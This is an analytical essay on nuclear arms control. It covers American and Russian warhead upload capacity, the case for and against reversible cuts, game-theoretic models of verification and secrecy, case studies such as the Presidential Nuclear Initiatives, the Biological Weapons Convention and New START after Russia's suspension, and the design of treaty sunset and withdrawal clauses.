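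The two countries did take one step that was hard to reverse, under a commercial agreement. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sell the product to the United States as reactor fuel. Dilution is cheap, and anyone who wanted the uranium for weapons again would have to re-enrich it. Plutonium is harder to make unusable in weapons because nearly every mixture of its isotopes can work in a bomb, and a chemical process can separate it from uranium. The plutonium agreement of 2000 had no comparable commercial appeal. It stalled over cost, politics and method, with each side criticising the other's preferred method.

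### How many warheads could the United States have put back?

The Congressional Research Service published figures for the force that the United States planned to keep under the Moscow Treaty. Readers can use them to calculate how much unused room for warheads the missiles would have had.

The plan included 450 Minuteman III land-based missiles, which can carry up to three warheads each, and 288 Trident submarine missiles, which can carry up to eight. Fully loaded, they would have held 3,654 warheads (450 × 3 + 288 × 8). The planned loading was 450 to 500 warheads on the Minutemen and 1,056 to 1,152 on the Tridents, a total of 1,506 to 1,652. The United States could therefore have complied with a limit of 2,200 while keeping room on its missiles for 2,002 to 2,148 more warheads than it planned to load.

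This is an upper bound for those 738 missiles. Some Minutemen had fittings for only one warhead, and a fully loaded missile has a shorter range, which restricts where a submarine can patrol. The extra warheads also had to come from a reserve of some 2,400, based on Powell's estimate of about 4,600 warheads in all, and that reserve had to supply the bombers and provide spares too. However, the sum leaves out the bombers and the two submarines in overhaul. The true figure for the whole force depends on how many stored weapons were in working order, which the published tables do not include.

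### Estimates for 2026

New START later reduced both forces further, but each side could still add many weapons when the treaty expired. The table gives estimates of how many, published that month by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically | 200–300 |
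| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Bombers would be the quickest to load. The United States took them off alert in 1992 but keeps hundreds of weapons at their bases, which crews could load within days or weeks. Loading the bombers would make the force readier to strike but would hardly change the official total of deployed warheads under either New START's counting rule for bombers or the American reading of the Moscow Treaty.

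Adding warheads to the submarines' missiles would take many months. Each missile now carries four or five warheads on average and has room for eight. Planners are unlikely to fill every missile, because a submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot fire a smaller salvo at a single target. The Federation therefore halves its theoretical figure. The Navy could also reopen the four launch tubes on each submarine that it closed to comply with New START. Congress has provided $62 million for this, and the work would probably take several months, if not years.

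Adding warheads to land-based missiles takes longer than adding them to submarine-based ones. Each of the 400 deployed American land-based missiles carries one warhead, and about half could carry three. The Air Force also has 50 empty silos in working condition, but refilling them would probably take several years. Both jobs would draw on the same staff and money as a modernisation programme that is already late.

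The American figures add up to about 2,000 weapons at most, or 1,600 to 1,700 with the more realistic figure for submarines. *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites estimates of 1,900 within a decade. These numbers agree fairly well, but they are measures of capacity, not forecasts. The Federation considers a full upload by either side highly unlikely, though it would nearly double both arsenals.

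### Insurance and threat

After the Cold War the United States dismantled thousands of warheads and stored others in case relations with Russia worsened. William Perry, the defense secretary, described this in 1994 as hedging against an uncertain future. Ford argues that without this hedge the country would have reduced its deployed forces much more slowly and might have stopped sooner. In 2002 the United States rejected Russia's demand for irreversible cuts, and it then carried out reversible ones ahead of schedule. This fits Ford's claim, though nobody can test it directly.

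A reserve that one country keeps as insurance looks like a threat to the other. A Russian planner who sees room for 2,000 more American warheads has to consider that the Americans might use it, whatever their reason for keeping it. Russian critics of the Moscow Treaty called this spare capacity America's "redeployment potential". If one side draws on its reserve, the other can do the same. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official whom CFR interviewed, favours a modest upload because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that this would help, because Russia and China would probably add warheads too and the original problem would return.

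Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends partly on how fast the reserve can return to service. China's build-up has taken years, so a reserve that needs a year to redeploy would still be useful insurance against it, and Russia would have months to see the change and respond. Bomber weapons that crews can load within days protect against a sudden shock, but they would also alarm a rival most in a crisis. A treaty could reduce the threat and keep the insurance by requiring the parties to store warheads far from their launchers or disable some of the launchers, which would make redeployment slower and easier to observe.

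Ford extends the case for reversibility to factories. After the Cold War, the United States reduced its weapons plants so far that they can now do little more than maintain the existing arsenal. Ford fears that this has encouraged Russia and China to build up, because they know the United States would struggle to compete. This is possible, but both countries have other motives for building up, and Ford gives no evidence of what either government was thinking.

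### Races to re-arm

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell applied the same reasoning to a world with no nuclear weapons. Former nuclear powers would keep the materials, staff and factories to rebuild their arsenals at short notice. Any government tempted to cheat would know that the others could soon catch up and leave it with no lasting advantage. Schell's idea became known as weaponless deterrence. The US National Academy of Sciences, in a report that Cliff and colleagues quote, argued that a state able to rebuild would also have less reason to hide a few bombs in case others had done so.

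But the Academy also warned that legal preparations would make cheating easier, and harder to detect, because states could hide a secret programme among permitted activities. It feared that states might make a crisis worse by rushing to re-arm. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this objection in his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* He imagined governments with plans ready to rebuild their weapons, commandeer aircraft to deliver them and attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, because the first country to obtain a few bombs could threaten the others or strike before they caught up. Ford favours reversible cuts, but he also thinks weaponless deterrence would probably not work.

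Schell's scheme depends on factories that can survive an attack. If one country could destroy another's factories with conventional weapons, the threat to rebuild nuclear weapons would deter nobody. James Acton and George Perkovich, two arms-control analysts, point out that protecting the factories conflicts with verification, because inspectors would need to know where they were and what they did. They also doubt that governments could keep skilled people for decades in a programme that was not allowed to build anything.

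The force of Schelling's objection depends on how much advantage a head start gives. In a world without nuclear weapons the advantage could be large, and Mayhew and colleagues note that even ten weapons might be highly consequential. It is much smaller between two countries with about 1,550 deployed warheads each. If one of them added 500 over several months, the other would still have submarines at sea that could retaliate, so it would not need to match the increase within days. Schelling's race is therefore a serious objection to Schell's plan but a weaker one to the stored warheads that New START allowed, where the likelier danger is a slow and expensive build-up. The objection would grow stronger if the limits on deployed warheads fell, because a reserve of 2,000 warheads would double a deployed force of 2,000 but multiply a force of 200 by eleven. Bunn therefore argues that the two countries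 should reduce their stocks of warheads and fissile material along with their deployed forces.

### Theft and unequal reserves

Critics of the Moscow Treaty worried about theft, which is a reason to dismantle surplus warheads. But dismantlement alone leaves fissile material that also needs protection until it is diluted or made hard to recover. Deployed warheads are not necessarily safer than stored ones either. The Federation of American Scientists warns that live weapons loaded onto bombers would be considerably more vulnerable to accidents and terrorist attacks than weapons left in storage.

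Identical rules can also favour the side with spare launchers, as Russian critics complained in 2002, but the gap is smaller now. The Federation's more realistic estimates are that the United States could add 800 to 900 warheads to its missiles and Russia 600 to 700. If the United States filled every submarine missile, it could add 1,200 to 1,300. Russia has more warheads in reserve, according to CFR, but it can deploy only as many as its missiles and bombers can carry.

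The United States could probably add more warheads in the first year or two after a limit ended. If the competition continued for a decade, more would depend on which country could build new warheads and missiles, and the advantage could pass to Russia. Russia can make new warheads, while American plants, as Ford describes them, still cannot produce many. A rule about stored warheads does not limit the production of new ones or of missiles.

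## Limits without verification

A state can respond to a rival's reversal only after noticing it. Yet governments have signed many agreements that gave them no new way to check on each other, and some of those limits seem to have held for years.

### Levels of oversight

The weakest agreements have no measures for checking compliance. With self-reporting, each party declares what it holds or has destroyed, but nobody has a right to check the declaration. Consultation lets the parties raise complaints, as they could in the Moscow Treaty's commission, but doesn't oblige anyone to produce evidence. SALT I relied on national technical means, mainly satellites. The INF Treaty, START I and New START gave each party a legal right to carry out the inspections the treaty allowed at the other's bases.

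Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala. The highest level was "verified compliance", where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report, followed by self-reporting, consultation and no oversight. No oversight was the most common level, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about 50. Negotiators concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

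The exact share deserves some caution because the analysis came out of a two-day research event and its categories do not fit every treaty. National technical means have no level of their own, so it is unclear where SALT I belongs. The essay lists the SALT talks among the achievements of the inspection era, although SALT I provided for no inspections. It counts New START as verified compliance, although the inspectors came from the other party rather than an independent body. The essay's heading also describes the 40 percent as a share of regulated weapons, but the team counted agreements, as the text says. At the same event, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) took a finer approach in *Trust but Quantify*, scoring 31 agreements on six features, including national technical means, the independence of inspectors and the depth of their access. Readers set the weight of each feature, so the ranking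 depends partly on their choices.

Even a rough count shows that governments often accept limits without oversight. It does not show whether they keep them.

### Transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreement, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it might refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

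They put this into a mathematical model of two states dividing some disputed goods. One state can arm in secret. The other can watch it, and can respond with a costly action such as war or an arms race. Under a deal, the first state does not arm and the second rewards it with a better share of the goods. The conditions below are theirs, with simpler symbols:

- δ, a number below 1, is how much a state values the next period compared with the present one. If the goods are worth 1 in each period, their total value is 1/(1 − δ).
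- k is the cost of one period of secret arming, and λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- N is what the arming state can expect to get once it has the new weapons, and P is what it gets if the other state catches it and the deal collapses.
- S is the surplus from the deal: the total value minus what both states would get after a collapse.

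The transparency condition says that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus their cost. The square bracket on the left is the chance that one period of cheating ends the deal, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes public or because the other state detects it first. The surplus S is the most the cheating state can lose. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left-hand side, so the deal fails if monitoring falls below a minimum level.

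The security condition applies only when the arming state admits inspectors or otherwise helps the other side to watch it:

1 + δM(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here M(τ) is what the monitoring state would get by attacking or racing while it has access, and it may rise with τ because inspectors learn useful secrets. C is what the arming state would get without a deal if it kept its territory closed. The arming state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C]. The 1 is the value that the two states share in the current period, before either can act. If the two ways of breaking the deal are together worth more than all the goods, no division can keep both states in the deal, and this sets a maximum level of monitoring.

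To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose δ is 0.9, so the total value is 10, and conflict gives the monitoring state 6 and the arming state 3, with 1 lost in the fighting. Then S is 1, and P and C are both 3. Suppose also that secret arming costs 0.2 and has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. Monitoring must then detect an attempt with a probability of at least 9 percent per period if new weapons would raise the arming state's share from 3 to 7, and at least 20 percent if they would raise it to 8.

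In the case where N is 7, the security condition holds only while M stays below about 6.8, compared with 6 before any inspections. If every inspection system good enough to deter cheating would push M up to 7, no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions. The minimum then lies above the maximum, and the two states arm even though both would be better off with a deal. (Inspections can also change S and P, because a state that catches a cheat may now prefer to attack.)

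Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing of military value, imperfect monitoring would always be enough to support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their account, the obstacle is that inspectors might learn other secrets kept near the limited weapons. A ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases, where the work is small in scale and easy to disguise.

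States can agree to limits without inspections when satellites, spies and newspapers already provide the minimum information needed to detect violations. Neither side then has to take the security risk of opening its sites to inspectors. Such deals are most likely when the limited weapons are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart from civilian goods, and when a small violation would bring little advantage. For example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side is already allowed 100.

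In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman model a case in which both states can arm and monitor each other. The surplus from an agreement must then exceed the two states' combined temptation to cheat, so good monitoring of one side can partly make up for poor monitoring of the other.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm if it had no deal. They set aside cases where it would not, because those states do not need an agreement. But governments do sign agreements they do not need, and the Moscow Treaty was probably one. An unverified limit can hold because outsiders can see enough to detect violations, because nobody wants to exceed it, or by luck, and it may also only appear to hold.

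### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003 is their example of a case where no deal was possible. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work, and foreign governments learned of some of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Monitoring from outside the country was plainly too weak. But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors had good reason to visit both, but what they learned there could have helped his enemies reach him. Saddam and senior officials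 discussed this danger in recordings that American forces later captured. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and its obstruction helped to convince Washington that it was still hiding something.

Other scholars doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, did so at modest cost after the invasion. That shows it was technically possible, but Iraq's government had already fallen, so the inspections could no longer threaten its security.

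Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but not armies or air forces. No navy could build a battleship in secret, and construction took years, so the Washington Naval Treaty did without inspectors. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought a large one would soon be discovered. Aircraft were different because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Allied supervisors had monitored the German army and aircraft industry after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked, but Britain would not accept such monitoring at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

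Coe and Vaynman compare a failed superpower proposal with a successful one. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors too. SALT I later froze launchers, which satellites could count. Coe and Vaynman credit the change to American spy satellites, but the comparison supports this less clearly than they suggest. Their appendix dates SALT I to 1979, but it was signed in 1972. The satellites had improved by then but were not new, since the first American photographic satellites flew in 1960. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge, in a footnote to the appendix, that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, so it had another reason to agree.

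Their evidence from the INF talks is stronger, because the documents show officials weighing the trade-off directly. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such visits to its own factories. The later talks settled on regular access to one Soviet missile plant. A sensor at the gate would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted type. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

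The three histories support the claim that secrecy has blocked particular agreements. They support the formal model less firmly, because nobody can measure M or τ and because a scholar who knows that talks failed may easily judge the trade-off severe. The four agreements below either had no inspections of their own or lost them.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those designed for the battlefield, from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to put naval and air-defence warheads in central storage. In January 1992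 Boris Yeltsin confirmed these pledges for Russia and added that it would eliminate a third of its tactical warheads at sea, half of those for air-defence missiles and half of those for aircraft.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political promises made in speeches that did not define which weapons they covered or what counted as withdrawal. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, classes them as "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that neither side could verify. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, Bush's promise to withdraw weapons from ships and naval aircraft applied only in "normal circumstances", so the United States could put them back in a crisis.

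The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons, including about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles, in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, as they had promised, even though the Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime.

Most of the other evidence about Russia comes from Russian officials. In October 2004 the Foreign Ministry announced that Russia had carried out practically all of its pledges. The US State Department replied that Russia had done so "for the most part", as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Debate Tactical Nuclear Arms*. In 2007 a Russian general reported nuclear cuts of 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in missile defence and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. These figures are close to what Yeltsin had promised. For the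 ground forces, the general repeated the commitment to remove all nuclear weapons but did not say that the removal was complete.

American assessments of Russia's compliance have changed several times. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not publicly accounted for several types of warhead, but it raised no such concern in its 2017 compliance report. In 2020 the United States judged that Russia was breaking its promise on ground forces by keeping nuclear warheads for short-range missiles. In a later report it found Russia in compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia may have changed its behaviour between these reports, but it is at least as likely that officials interpreted the same thin evidence differently.

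The size of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 was itself uncertain, with estimates ranging from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700. In 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry said the arsenal had been reduced by 75 percent, which would have left between 3,000 and about 5,400 weapons, depending on the estimate. Even if the percentage was accurate, a foreign government could learn little from it about how many weapons remained.

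The two governments' motives explain the result better than outside monitoring, which cannot have contributed much because satellites cannot count artillery shells in a bunker. Bush worried that Moscow might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up, and Moscow had its own reasons to bring the weapons home. Russia kept its pledges least well for the weapons it later found a use for. By 2008 its most senior military officer was describing those weapons as a restraint on NATO's larger conventional forces. Some luck also helped, since the three republics could have kept their weapons after independence.

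### The Moscow Treaty and START I's inspectors

Until 5 December 2009 the parties to the Moscow Treaty could still inspect each other's bases under START I. These inspections were of limited use for verifying the Moscow Treaty, because START I's inspectors checked missiles against the number of warheads attributed to them, while the Moscow Treaty limited the warheads actually deployed. A Russian inspector could therefore have found everything in order under START I without learning whether the Americans had fewer than 2,200 warheads deployed.

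When START I lapsed, neither side had any inspection rights until New START entered into force 14 months later. But START I's data exchanges had given each side 15 years of information about the other's forces. That information remained useful during the gap because missiles and submarines are too large to add in secret on any scale so quickly.

The gap was nevertheless a poor test of an unverified limit. The ceiling of 2,200 warheads did not yet apply, so neither party could have broken it in 2010. Both governments also wanted the new treaty, which they signed that April, and a sudden build-up would have wrecked the talks. The parties had put off verification talks after 2002 without visible harm, but that was because neither wanted more warheads.

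### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright and provides for no inspections. The model implies that it should have been very hard to enforce from outside. A laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen in equipment that also makes vaccines, in a building that looks ordinary from above. The ban is also total, so even a small secret stock could bring a large advantage.

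The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so signing did not require it to give up anything it still wanted. The Soviet Union also signed, then expanded its programme, partly behind an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that the anthrax came from a weapons plant, but could not prove it or demand entry. The scale of the programme became clear in the West only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force.

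An accident and a defector exposed the Soviet violation, which no agreed measure had detected, much as a defection revealed Iraq's biological work. The convention did not fail completely, since the United States kept its side of the bargain. But the United States complied because it did not want the weapons, and it did not return to them when it learned of the Soviet violation. In the model's terms, the two governments had a treaty but no deal, because nothing in the treaty removed the advantage of cheating for the party that wanted to cheat.

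The discovery did not lead to inspections either. The historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman cite, conclude that from 1991 the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia, primarily to protect its own biodefence programme. Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) reports that American officials still doubt Russia's compliance and that the State Department has raised this concern in its annual reviews.

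This is the clearest failure of the four, and it weakens any general claim that unverified limits work. It also involved the kind of activity that is hardest to see from outside.

### New START without inspectors, 2020 to 2026

New START is a rarer case, in which a numerical limit stayed in force after verification had stopped. Inspections stopped with the pandemic. In August 2022, the Arms Control Association reports, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own did not have equal access. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. On 28 February 2023 it formally suspended its participation and stopped sending data.

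Vladimir Putin argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were supporting Ukraine. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's security condition, since what an inspector learns is more useful when the inspector's government is helping an enemy. But Putin was also using the treaty to bargain. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his terms for resuming were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and Britain in arms-control talks.

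Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits during the suspension. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid and treated the treaty as still binding. In response to Russia's violations, it stopped giving Russia its data in March 2023 and its notifications in June, but it continued to eliminate some missiles under the treaty's procedures.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the information American officials had lost. Twice a year, each side had declared its total of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Each side could also inspect the other's bases up to ten times a year. The host stated how many reentry vehicles were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted. Notifications also showed when missiles entered or left service,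 for example when a submarine went in for long repairs and its warheads came off the deployed total.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it could deter large-scale cheating. If a country had secretly overloaded 30 of its 300 deployed missiles, inspectors who picked ten at random would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the country had overloaded only three, the chance would be about 10 percent. Real inspectors had to choose within the base they were visiting, so the true odds would differ. But the low chance of detecting small-scale cheating shows why the State Department conceded that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's total.

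The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It thought Russia was probably close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded that number at times. It could not certify compliance, but did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security.

If Russia did exceed the limit, it may have done so unintentionally. One submarine carries dozens of warheads, so a force just below the limit could exceed it when a submarine returned from repairs. With data exchanges, the United States could have tracked such changes and asked about them. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to stay within the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns.

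Outside monitoring probably helped a good deal here. Satellites and other intelligence gave American officials confidence that they could detect large violations, and small ones mattered little when each side had about 1,550 warheads. The officials also had a recent baseline from the nine years of New START inspections before the pandemic. That baseline was getting older, however, and a new missile or a change in warhead loading would have made it less reliable.

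Russia also had little reason to exceed the limit. A few dozen extra warheads would have gained it almost nothing, while an obvious breach would have invited the United States to use its own spare capacity to deploy more warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, but the proposal suggests that Russia still preferred the limits to an open competition. Public evidence indicates that Russia roughly kept to the limit for three years after suspending its participation, though nobody outside Russia could say whether it complied exactly.

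## Sunset clauses and other ways to end a treaty

When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States replied that the suspension had no legal force. The treaty's end on 5 February 2026 raised no such legal question, because the parties had already used their one extension and the treaty lapsed without action by either government.

Unlike a sunset clause, the other ways of ending or interrupting a treaty require someone to act. In a withdrawal, one party gives notice and leaves, which ends the treaty if it has only two parties. In a termination by consent, all the parties agree to end it. A suspension pauses the obligations but leaves the treaty in existence. A review is a meeting where the parties discuss how the treaty is working, and it does not by itself end the treaty.

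In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a survey of research on treaty design, Helfer classes withdrawal as a unilateral act and limited duration, suspension and termination as collective ones. Negotiators do adopt a sunset clause collectively, but if an extension needs both parties' consent, either can end the treaty on the set date by declining to extend it. A party that declines to extend doesn't have to give notice or a reason, unlike one that withdraws.

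### The rules of treaty law

The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO, 1980). The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's provisions as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice.

Article 54 gives the two ordinary ways for a treaty to end: under its own provisions, such as a sunset clause, or at any time by consent of all the parties. The parties can also replace a treaty with a later one on the same subject, as the United States and Russia did when New START superseded the Moscow Treaty.

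Article 56 covers treaties that contain no provision on ending or leaving. A party cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least 12 months' notice. Negotiators who want an easy exit therefore have to write one into the treaty. *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos's book on how states design agreements, suggests that fixed terms may be deliberate departures from this default of indefinite duration.

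Article 62 makes it hard for a government to escape a treaty by arguing that circumstances have changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach has caused. If a state accepted a limit of 1,000 missiles and its rival later grew much richer, the state might have good reason to regret the limit. But its obligation would still be to keep no more than 1,000 missiles, so Article 62 would probably not release it.

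A serious breach gives a better ground for leaving. Article 60 allows a party to a bilateral treaty to terminate it, or suspend all or part of it, if the other party commits a material breach. In either case, the party is expected under the convention to notify the other side of its reasons and, unless the matter is especially urgent, wait at least three months for objections.

These rules help to explain why the United States objected when Russia suspended New START in 2023. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. To suspend it without American consent, Russia needed an exceptional ground, such as a material breach by the United States or a fundamental change of circumstances. Withdrawing would therefore have been easier than lawfully suspending the treaty.

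Suspension and expiry also have different consequences. During a suspension, Article 72 bars the parties from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. When a treaty ends, Article 70 releases them from any further duty to perform it, unless they agreed otherwise. A country that deployed hundreds of extra warheads during a lawful suspension might therefore break the law, but it would not if it deployed them the day after expiry.

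### Six designs

The table sorts end clauses by what happens if the parties do nothing. It includes two agreements not yet discussed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, but its negotiators also had to decide how its limits would end.

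| Design | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with an option to extend | START I (15 years), New START (ten years) | The limits end on the set date |
| Limit that expires as it takes effect | Moscow Treaty (31 December 2012) | The limit binds for one day |
| Minimum term, then notice | Washington Naval Treaty (until the end of 1936) | The limits continue |
| Term followed by a conference | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (25 years) | No automatic result; the parties must meet and decide |
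| Staggered expiry | Iran nuclear deal (mostly ten to 25 years) | The limits end one after another |
| No end date, with an exit for supreme interests | ABM Treaty, INF Treaty | The limits continue |

START I required the parties to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension, and they could extend it repeatedly. New START allowed only one extension. After the parties used it in 2021, they needed a new agreement to keep the limits in force beyond 2026.

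The Washington Naval Treaty would continue until a party ended it, rather than expiring on a set date. No party could end it before 31 December 1936, and after that it would remain in force until two years after one of them gave notice. Notice from any of the five naval powers would end the treaty for all of them, and they would have to hold a conference within a year. A navy that wanted to build more battleships had to announce its intention two years ahead, which gave the others time to persuade it to stay or to prepare their own shipyards. With a fixed term, everyone also knows in advance when the limits may end, but not whether anyone plans to exceed them.

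The limits in the Iran deal had different end dates. The cap on the number of working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years. For 15 years, Iran could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. International inspectors would monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium concentrate for 25. The monitoring would therefore outlast the main limits, whereas under the INF Treaty the right to inspect bases ended long before the ban did. With a staggered schedule, the limits don't all expire on the same day. But each end date can start its own dispute, and critics can cite the earliest as the date when the agreement starts to fail.

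The ABM and INF treaties had no end date. A party could leave on six months' notice by invoking its supreme interests, and it had to state which events threatened them. Arms-control treaties with fixed terms usually contain a similar clause, so a government can often leave before the term ends. The Moscow Treaty was unusual because a party could leave without giving a reason.

Among treaties generally, though, Helfer reports that most exit clauses do not require a party to give reasons, and that the most common notice periods are six and 12 months. In one random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 percent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a larger sample. Nineteen percent, including some of the same agreements, had an escape clause, which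 lets a party set aside an obligation without leaving the treaty. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

### A term as a trial period

Two states may both expect to gain from an agreement without knowing which of them will gain more. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, built a mathematical model in which a limited term lets them find out and then adjust the bargain. A reader's summary, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), gives the steps of its simplest version, which has two states and two periods:

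1. The states bargain over how to divide the expected gains. If they cannot agree on a division, there is no agreement.
2. They choose between one agreement that covers both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between.
3. The first period passes. Both states see how well they did and revise their beliefs about how the agreement divides the gains.
4. If they chose the short agreements, they can now realign the division. If they chose the long one, they must keep to the original terms or renege, which is costly and leads to new negotiations.

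In the model, both states dislike risk, care about the future and start with the same beliefs. Negotiating is a burden for them, and writing a contract that covers every possible event would be too great a burden.

States can therefore be expected to want a short term and a renegotiation more when they are less sure how the agreement will divide the gains, and less when there is more noise, meaning changes in their fortunes that have nothing to do with the agreement. Suppose a country feels safer five years after signing a limit on warships. If its rival also had a financial crisis in those years, the country cannot easily tell how much of its safety came from the limit. It would then go to the trouble of renegotiating without having learned much.

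In the full version of the model, time continues indefinitely. The states can sign a permanent agreement immediately, or sign a limited-term agreement and follow it with a permanent one. If they choose a limited term, they must also decide when to renegotiate. Renegotiating too early means they will have learned little, while waiting too long may leave one of them under a bad bargain for years.

Investment treaties provide some independent support for the part about learning. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that governments reopen these treaties when they discover the legal and political consequences of what they signed, and links this learning to arbitration cases.

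For arms control, the model's most doubtful assumption is that renegotiation reflects only what the parties have learned, while their bargaining power stays the same. Two military rivals can hardly count on their bargaining power staying the same over ten or 15 years. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* points out that a state that expects to grow stronger also has reason to want an easy exit.

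### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five it recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and not to pass nuclear weapons on.

The two superpowers had wanted the NPT to be permanent. *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco's history of how the treaty became permanent, describes an American draft of 1965 and a Soviet one of 1967, both without an end date. American officials expected objections from countries without nuclear weapons and thought a review conference after five years would satisfy them.

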